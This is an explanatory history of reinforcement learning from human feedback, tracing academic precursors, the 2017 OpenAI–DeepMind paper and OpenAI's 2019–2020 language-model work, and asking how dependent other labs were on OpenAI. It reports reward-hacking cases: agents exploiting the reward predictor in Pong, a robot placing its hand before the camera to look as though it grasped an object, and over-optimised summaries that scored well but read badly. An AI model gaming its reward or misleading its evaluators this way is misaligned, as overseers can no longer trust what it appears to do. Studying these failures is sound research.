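# How far human-feedback research outside OpenAI depended on OpenAI's work

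## What human-feedback training is, and what would count as independence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. The method became widely known in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train it. By then DeepMind (a London laboratory and sister company of Google), Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees), Google itself, Meta and several university groups had also trained models on human feedback. How much they depended on OpenAI's work matters in a dispute about ChatGPT, over whether OpenAI's safety researchers, who did much of the early research, deserve credit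 or blame for the assistants that followed.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At this stage it continues whatever text it is given, whether or not the result is useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

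### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

The training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, including some from OpenAI's customers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out two weaknesses of imitation alone. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for copying poor examples along with good ones.

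Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Labellers see several answers to the same prompt and rank them. In InstructGPT's case they ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Why rankings and not marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, while comparisons proved almost as useful in tests on artificial tasks. To turn comparisons into scores, researchers assume that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a person preferring one answer to the other:

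P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward model's score. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, using the negative logarithm of the predicted probability as the loss. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores are corrected by more. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. This is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that their labellers' own answers averaged zero.

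The formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is much older than language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, likened it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers, so a limited stock of human judgements can steer a great deal of training. That is also the danger. The reward model is a rough stand-in for the labellers, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. A model that trains against it without restraint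 will find strange text that happens to score well. Researchers therefore subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model, known as the KL penalty:

R = r − β·log(π/π0)

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π0 is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 2.0 and training has raised the answer's probability from 1% to 8%. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is 2.08. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.21 and the reward falls to 1.79. If β is 0.5 (both values are illustrative), the penalty is 1.04 and the reward falls to 0.96, which is less than the model would get for a plainer answer that scores 1.2 and has not changed in probability. When an answer has become less likely than it was at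 the start, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus.

Stiennon and colleagues said the term discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues had already found, when training a model to write cheerful text, that letting it move further from the original model raised its reward but made its prose less natural.

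A group can adopt only part of this recipe. It can stop after supervised fine-tuning, or it can skip reinforcement learning and train a reward model only for reranking, which means generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. Lambert describes RLHF today as one component of a longer sequence that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Whether a laboratory "used OpenAI's method" therefore has to be judged separately for each stage.

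### Four kinds of dependence

A group outside OpenAI could have depended on OpenAI for its method, for staff, for artefacts such as code and data, or just for the knowledge that human-feedback training could work. Each kind of dependence leaves different evidence, and a group can depend heavily on OpenAI in one of these ways and not at all in another.

Dependence on method is the easiest kind to document, since authors often state whom they follow. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their methodology follows the two earlier OpenAI papers on summaries and style. But similar statements in the earlier OpenAI papers point to work outside the company. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it outside OpenAI on music and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues said they followed both Ziegler's paper and a paper on summaries by Florian Böhm and colleagues,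 who were also outside OpenAI. Ziegler's team had described Böhm's work as concurrent with its own. Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Saying that a paper follows another is quite different from calling the two concurrent, and merely listing a paper as related work is a weaker admission than either.

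Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors across many academic fields how far particular references had influenced the research choices in their own papers. Of the 17,154 references they rated, 54% had had minor or very minor influence. The estimated chance that a citation reflected major influence rose from about 6% for a paper with a single citation to about 21% for one with 10,000, so roughly four in five citations of even a very famous paper fall short of major influence by this estimate. The published version of the study, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, puts the advantage of the most cited papers at two to three times. Authors had also found about 42% of their references only after the early phase of the project, when they had already made many of the main choices. The survey covered papers from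 2015, and machine learning researchers in 2022 may have cited differently, but the results give good reason not to treat a citation of the 2017 paper as proof that the citing work grew out of it.

A citation can also reflect real influence even when the cited paper made little difference to what a team built. For example, a team may have copied a loss function from an OpenAI paper that it would otherwise have copied from someone else a month later. Conversely, a missing citation doesn't show independence, because researchers learn much from one another that they never mention in their papers.

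That last point is the reason for counting staff separately. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, first built at a Canadian defence laboratory. In *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he argued that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, which people learn by doing, and that citation maps record only the part that can be put into words. He later recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who worked from written articles alone built something that looked like a laser but would not lase. The wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. People who had visited a working laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while those with only a circuit diagram sensibly set it on the bench, which made the wire too long.

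In model training too, a published paper may not be enough to make a method work. Lambert recounts that direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that serves the same purpose as RLHF without a separate reward model, yielded no clearly impactful models for several months after its paper became public, until groups found that a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) worked.

Evidence about staff comes from author lists, affiliations and career records. According to a footnote in the InstructGPT paper, two of its authors had left OpenAI by the time it appeared: Amanda Askell for Anthropic, and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit. Jan Leike moved the other way, signing the 2017 paper from DeepMind and the 2022 paper as a team lead at OpenAI. Such records can't show what a person brought along. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks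 through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain know-how by recruiting engineers from employers who have it. On AI in particular, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of hiring among 16,000 American firms, starts from the observation that researchers know little about whether and how knowledge spreads through job moves. A move from OpenAI to a rival shows an opportunity for transfer. Showing that transfer happened requires more specific evidence, such as a person doing the same job at both places, or an unusual technique that turns up in both.

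The firmest evidence of dependence is the use of OpenAI's code, data or models. Ziegler and colleagues released code, some of their human labels and fine-tuned versions of a small 124-million-parameter model, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. A group that ran that code or trained on that dataset will usually have named it, and others can often check. But the absence of such use is only weak evidence of independence. The public version of the 2019 code worked only with the small model, and OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, its large 2020 model, so a laboratory that wanted RLHF at scale had to build most things itself even if it took every idea from OpenAI.

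Dependence on information is the hardest kind to trace, and it may matter most to a rich laboratory. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, examined how models like GPT-3 spread to other developers. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier concluded that they were held back because they lacked the insight of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up other developers' work. Those cases concern the scale of models, not human feedback, so they establish only that news of a success can influence a well-equipped rival. Evidence for this kind of dependence has to come from dates and testimony: when a project began, what its members had heard by then, and what they later said had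 persuaded their managers. A project under way before OpenAI published cannot have started because of the publication, though it may have changed course in response.

The best evidence against dependence is multiple discovery. Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines this as two actors independently arriving at the same idea or result, and adds that they probably draw in part on the same earlier work. RLHF's own ancestry includes an example. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit two groups with independently introducing reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. When several groups are converging on a result, removing one mostly changes the date, so it is more useful to ask how much later the result would have come than whether it would have come at all. For GPT-3, Rethink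 Priorities estimated that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have reached the same result about six months later, with a 90% interval from one month to eighteen. That interval is wide even though GPT-3 has been studied in detail, so any estimate for RLHF is unlikely to be precise.

### Independent of whom?

A group could be independent of OpenAI without being independent of researchers whose main aim was to make advanced AI less dangerous. The 2017 paper's six authors included two from OpenAI and three from DeepMind, and they presented the work as a step towards addressing concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Even if DeepMind's later assistants owed nothing to anything OpenAI did after 2017, they could still descend from safety research in London. That finding would reduce OpenAI's share of the credit or blame without changing the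 share of safety researchers as a group.

A company that took only PPO and GPT-3 from OpenAI would depend on OpenAI but not on its safety work. OpenAI developed PPO as a general algorithm for reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 was a demonstration of scale.

It is harder to establish why a group did its research than where its methods came from. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part", but in the same paper they also argued at length that the methods make better summaries. What researchers said at the time deserves more weight than what they recalled after ChatGPT, when they had reason to claim credit and avoid blame. A group whose papers give only better dialogue or better translation as the aim is a reasonable candidate for independence in motive, provided that its method did not come from people concerned about misaligned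 AI.

The main groups and systems, by year, are:

- **2017:** the joint OpenAI–DeepMind paper
- **2018:** DeepMind's research programme on reward modelling
- **2019:** Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI; Jaques and colleagues, and Böhm and colleagues, outside it
- **2020:** Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI
- **2021:** OpenAI's WebGPT; Anthropic's first paper on assistants
- **2022:** OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT; Google's LaMDA; DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow; Anthropic's RLHF assistant; Meta's BlenderBot 3
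- **2023:** Anthropic's Claude; Meta's Llama 2

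## Learning from human judgements up to the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper

Computer scientists were training machines on human approval well before OpenAI's founding in December 2015. Robot dogs learned tricks by clicker training, as real dogs do, and a program called Cobot learned to behave in an online chat world through rewards from its users. But in most reinforcement learning, the reward came from a formula, such as the score of a game, and an agent (the program that acts) gradually adjusted its policy (its rule for choosing what to do next) to collect more of it. This works only when someone can write the formula. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define, and several academic groups had developed methods that used this ability by the time OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper in June 2017.

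### Marks for single actions

Knox and Stone (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, built a recognisable ancestor of today's reward models. In *TAMER*, they asked nine people to watch a program play Tetris and give it positive or negative marks as it placed the pieces. The program learned from these marks to predict how its trainer would judge any placement. It calculated each prediction as a weighted sum of the changes the placement would make to 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. For each move, it chose the legal placement with the highest predicted mark. It looked no further ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer had already considered an action's later effects when marking it.

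By their third game the programs were clearing about 66 lines on average, while the fastest self-taught program in the comparison had needed 120 games to reach 50. Most trainers stopped giving marks by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could teach the program nothing more. Other methods did far better in the long run, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games. Human marks made learning faster, but this was on a single game and with features that researchers had chosen by hand.

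Knox and Stone already knew that marks have a drawback. A trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so an action that was praised earlier can be criticised later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues measured this effect in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a target quickly without crossing certain squares. On its third walk, every dog took the same mediocre route. Workers whose dog had behaved badly on the first two walks gave the first step of that walk an average of +9.8, on a scale from −50 to +50. The same step averaged −18.3 from workers whose dog had taken the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had started with the best route.

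MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a mark expresses how an action compares with the agent's present habits. Reinforcement learning already had a quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s if it carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The COACH algorithm treats each mark from the trainer as an estimate of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and uses it directly to make the action more or less probable, without building a model of the trainer. One of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, in under two minutes each. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, using camera images that the researchers had reduced to hand-built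 features of two coloured objects.

The same robot learned only three of the five behaviours with TAMER, and it tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off because its model had learned to predict a larger reward for that action. The language systems that OpenAI and others later built used a learned model of the judge, as TAMER did and COACH did not. But the problem COACH exposed is still a good argument for comparisons, because a person who sees two behaviours side by side doesn't need a fixed standard to say which is better.

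### Rankings of whole demonstrations

A group at the French institute INRIA and Université Paris-Sud came to use rankings for a different reason. They worked on swarm robotics, where engineers know what behaviour they want from the swarm but not what any one robot should do to produce it. Nobody can write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, but a person can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

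Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned this into a cycle. A robot demonstrates a policy from start to finish, and an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. The robot then updates an estimate of what the expert values, searches for a new policy that scores well on it and demonstrates that. To compute the estimate, the robot sorts its sensor and motor readings into clusters and records what fraction of the time it spent in each. The estimated quality of a demonstration is a weighted sum of those fractions:

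J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the share of time the robot spent in the first cluster and w₁ is that cluster's weight. The robot picks the weights so that, as far as possible, every demonstration the expert preferred scores higher than the one it was compared with by a set margin. In a simulated maze, a robot with eight infrared sensors first reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. A version that searched without the learned estimate needed 140. In a second task, two simulated robots had to explore an arena together, and the estimate sped up learning about tenfold.

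The "expert" in these experiments was a short program that always preferred, for example, the robot that got closer to the goal. The same is true of the follow-up, in which Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to get by with fewer questions. Their method compares each new demonstration u only with the best so far, u*, and chooses the new one to make this quantity, or rather a workable approximation of it, as large as possible:

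EUS(u) = average over w of max(w·u, w·u*)

The average covers all the weightings w that fit the expert's answers so far. A demonstration that would lose under all of them adds nothing to the average, so the robot doesn't show it to the expert. The method was tested on two standard problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. It needed about 15 demonstrations to match inverse reinforcement learning, a rival technique that starts from an expert's own demonstration. The policies were small neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. A third paper from the group, *Programming by Feedback* (2014), added an allowance for users with unreliable judgement.

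A group that included Johannes Fürnkranz published its own version in the same 2011 conference volume as the first Paris paper. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the two groups with independently introducing reinforcement learning from preferences. Fürnkranz's group ranked the actions available to an agent in a given situation, while the Paris group ranked whole policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues then set out a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), where they also derived their preferences from numerical scores rather than collecting them from people.

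By 2016 this research had come close to the later method. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, noted that existing methods for continuous control problems, such as moving a robot arm, required a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their method avoided this by estimating a reward function from pairwise comparisons of trajectories (records of what an agent saw and did) inside an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm. The field was also large enough to need a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, which Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) submitted in December 2016, six months before the OpenAI–DeepMind paper appeared. By then Akrour had moved to Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz worked, so the survey brought together members of both founding groups. The abstract's first point is that designing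 a reward function takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

An agent learning an Atari game from the screen needs thousands of hours of play, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and used a neural network, the reward predictor, to supply the reward for the rest. Their method runs three processes in parallel.

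In one of them, the agent plays and the predictor gives it a reward after every step. A standard algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn more reward. The team used advantage actor-critic for the games and trust region policy optimisation for simulated robots, and left nearly all the settings at their usual values. The agent never sees the game's own score, and the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displays it.

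The second process shows a person pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and each comparison takes them three to five seconds. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and picks those on which the predictors disagree most. There are usually three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the answers.

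The third process fits the predictors to the answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula and extends it to video by scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment.

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

Σr₁ is the total for the first clip and Σr₂ the total for the second. People judge whole clips, but the predictor has to spread each judgement over the individual moments, and after enough comparisons it can identify which moments people liked. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns P into 0.9P + 0.05. If the totals differ by 3, the plain formula gives 95% and the corrected one 91%. The corrected figure never passes 95%, however large the gap, which limits how much a single careless answer can distort the predictor.

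The agent then uses the updated predictors, and its changed behaviour provides new clips to judge. Comparisons arrive quickly at first and more slowly later. For the Atari games, the first 500 were of clips from an agent still acting at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward formula, so that the team could hide it from the agent and check the results against it afterwards. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The team also ran the tasks with the human judge replaced by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better because their instructions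 told them to favour robots standing upright.

Atari games were harder, and the results varied widely across the seven games, for each of which contractors made 5,500 comparisons. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human judgements beat the standard algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for passing one. On most other games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on artificial ones, or slightly worse. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Agents improved at Breakout and Space Invaders but never matched ordinary training, even with the artificial judge. The three DeepMind co-authors, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the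 system did not work at all on a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout". Each result with real people comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

The best-known result came from a task with no reward formula to check against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. In that time the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, and it produced a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. Leike and colleagues gave the backflip as an example of what the system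 could learn from a non-expert, but Christiano and colleagues state that they supplied the feedback for all these new behaviours themselves. The evidence that untrained people can supply the feedback comes from the contractors' work on the standard tasks.

Some of the most useful findings came from removing or changing parts of the method. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, agents exploited gaps in the predictor. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Choosing the clips on which the predictors disagreed, a feature inspired by earlier academic work, made learning worse on some tasks. OpenAI also described a different kind of failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object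 put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person judging to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

Money was no longer much of an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run would cost about $25.

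### What was new and what was inherited

Little in this design was new in principle, as the paper acknowledges. Its related-work section lists ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings. The cycle of comparing, estimating and improving is the same as the Paris group's. The method of asking for judgements on short clips instead of full demonstrations "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. The Paris group had suggested in 2011 that an expert might be reacting to only part of a demonstration. The idea of choosing clips by disagreement came from Christian Daniel and colleagues. One of the two training algorithms came from Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, and the other from John Schulman and colleagues.

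Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their main contribution. The Paris papers had used continuous tasks with up to four degrees of freedom and a reward that was a weighted sum of prepared features. The new system handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and raw Atari screens without prepared features. Wilson's team had tested their method only on artificial judgements, and TAMER had dealt with tasks that an agent can learn fairly quickly. Short clips let Christiano's team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group with less than ten times as much human time.

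The earlier experiments support that claim, since their learners were either networks with at most a few hundred adjustable numbers or weighted sums of a couple of dozen features. It is harder to say how long the step would have taken without OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which appeared three months after their paper, extended the Texas method to complex inputs such as game screens. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling, and all nine agents matched or beat their trainer's average score. The June paper could have influenced this work, so it isn't a clear case of independent discovery. But the trainers gave marks, as in 2008, and the work plainly continued the older research. Somebody was likely to combine human feedback with deep networks around this time, although *Deep TAMER* tested the combination on only one game, while the June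 paper covered seven games and eight robot tasks.

A later group could therefore take from the 2017 paper its specific combination of a neural reward predictor, pairwise comparisons and deep reinforcement learning, or the finding that this combination was practical with ordinary contractors. The paper did not provide the whole recipe for a chat assistant, since it contains no language model, supervised fine-tuning stage, PPO or KL penalty.

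### Who did the work

The version in the conference proceedings gives the six authors, in this order, with these affiliations:

- Paul F Christiano, OpenAI
- Jan Leike, DeepMind
- Tom B Brown, Google Brain, with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI"
- Miljan Martic, DeepMind
- Shane Legg, DeepMind
- Dario Amodei, OpenAI

Counting Brown where he did the work, each laboratory supplied three authors.

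Christiano has since described how the project began. He had been writing about training AI systems on human evaluations since 2015, and made it a project when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Most of the machine learning researchers he had talked to thought such evaluations were too expensive to be practical. He hoped to change their minds, because the more ambitious safety methods he had in mind would depend on the same kind of feedback. At first he thought of using artificial feedback to show that the amount required was realistic, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling.

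Amodei's advice greatly affected what the paper could claim. The Paris experiments of 2011 and 2012 had already used artificial judges, and a paper that used only those would have left open whether contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm could train a deep network. The published paper still includes the stand-in judge from the original plan.

Christiano gave this account after ChatGPT's release, while defending the research against people who thought it had done harm, so it needs support from records made at the time. Those records support what he said about the motive. The paper cites concerns about misaligned AI. OpenAI presented the method as a step towards safe AI and credited "DeepMind's safety team", and Leike and colleagues introduced it as a product of DeepMind's own technical safety work. Christiano's account is the only evidence for Amodei's part.

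DeepMind's share of the work is harder to determine. Leike and colleagues called the paper the first result of a continuing collaboration and named the three people on each side, but they did not say who had designed the algorithm, written the code or run the experiments. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say who did what either. The contractors' instructions include a request to message "@tom" on Slack if the clips run out, which suggests that Brown managed the labelling from OpenAI. At DeepMind, Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that incur a cost to observe their rewards, a problem closely related to that of expensive human feedback. Christiano recalls that OpenAI initiated the project, and no comparable account from DeepMind contradicts him, but that doesn't establish how the two groups shared the work.

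Any group whose methods derive from the 2017 paper therefore built on work by DeepMind as well as OpenAI, and indirectly on the academic work in Paris, Darmstadt and Texas. A citation of the paper can't by itself show that a group depended on OpenAI in particular. This matters most for DeepMind, whose 2018 research programme on reward modelling built on a paper that three of its own researchers had co-written.

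## OpenAI's language-model papers, 2019 to 2022

After the Atari and robot experiments worked, Christiano wanted to try the method on language models and hoped to finish in the first half of 2018. By his later account, his first attempt was a prototype that Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 papers, helped him build in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, then the usual type of neural network for text, and the results weren't promising enough to justify a larger version. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, was even more convinced that language was the right place to study the method. He planned to start with human feedback and go on to debate, a proposed safety technique in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build a lot of software for working with language models because colleagues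 were still developing GPT-2.

The team published its first paper in September 2019, and OpenAI published two more in 2020 and 2022. The three papers turned a method for training game-playing agents into the three-stage process used to train ChatGPT. Each of the first two also revealed faults that the researchers tried to fix in the next project.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

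Workers from the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best, so they had to read each passage only once for four outputs. The 2017 formula for two options extends to four:

P(worker picks output 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

Ziegler's team made the reward model from a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it could use what GPT-2 had already learned about language. If four outputs score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the reward model predicts that a worker will pick the first one 61% of the time.

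GPT-2 then went through two million rounds of PPO, writing one output and receiving one score in each. The KL penalty, an idea from outside OpenAI, proved essential. Without it, a model rewarded for positive text wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". For the style tasks, the team set a target for how far the model should drift from its starting point. The software raised the penalty's weight, β, by up to 2% at a time when the model drifted past the target and lowered it when the model drifted less. For cheerful text the target was 10 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). Over a continuation of 24 tokens, which are words or word fragments, the trained model therefore typically gave each token about 1.5 times the probability that the original model would have.

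OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) found that changing the style of the model's writing took little data. After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, workers preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 gave no further improvement. Human judgements also worked better than scores from an existing program for telling positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Workers preferred the cheerful model to one trained on those scores 77% of the time.

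Ziegler and colleagues trained their main summarization models on 60,000 human comparisons and called the resulting models "smart copiers". These models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, but they chose where to copy from. The Reddit model began 28% of its summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". Workers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred a copy of the first three sentences to both kinds of summary.

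The researchers didn't share the workers' preference for copied summaries. They thought the human-written ones were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a worker agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Copying did make it easier to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate from the model that copied and 8 from a model that had learned by imitating human summaries. But workers also had a reason unrelated to quality to favour copies, since their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and spotting a copied sentence is much faster than checking a paraphrase for errors.

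Ziegler and colleagues blamed how they had collected the data for letting this go unnoticed. Their software sent workers new outputs throughout training and typically needed answers within about 30 minutes to keep retraining the reward model. That left little time to check the workers' judgement, and the team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended. For their next project, they planned to collect judgements in large batches between training runs. Separately, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because workers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only such text, in natural English, while the researchers were asleep.

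### Closer contact with labellers, 2020

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For the next paper, Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts, partly because copying a few sentences from a post rarely makes a good summary. They used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected only slightly more comparisons than in 2019 but worked very differently with the people who made them.

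OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Recruits practised by comparing summaries that the researchers had already judged, and for some comparisons they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. In the real task, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post it summarized, because a reader who knows the post can miss an ambiguity. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

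On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. But in 2019 labellers had agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with one another, and here they did not. The paper's appendix describes the whole procedure step by step, so another laboratory could copy it as easily as the algorithm.

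Stiennon's team also settled the order of the training stages. In 2019 the main summarizers had gone straight from GPT-2's original training to reinforcement learning. A variant that first imitated human summaries had copied far less, but workers had liked it less. In 2020 the team began with supervised fine-tuning, then used both the reward model and reinforcement learning to improve on the result. They also made a smaller change to PPO, which needs an estimate of the score that an unfinished summary will eventually get. They used a separate network for this estimate, because training one network both to write summaries and to estimate their scores had partly destroyed the model's language ability early in training.

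The results were much better. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 70%. This fell to 65% after a correction for length, since labellers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write up to the limit. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without having trained on any. On this task, human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did, a finding that would interest any laboratory paying for ever larger models.

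The team also trained models with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least. One heavily trained model summarized a post by a man who wondered whether he was too old for gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Any group that copied the method would therefore have to work out how strong to make its own penalty.

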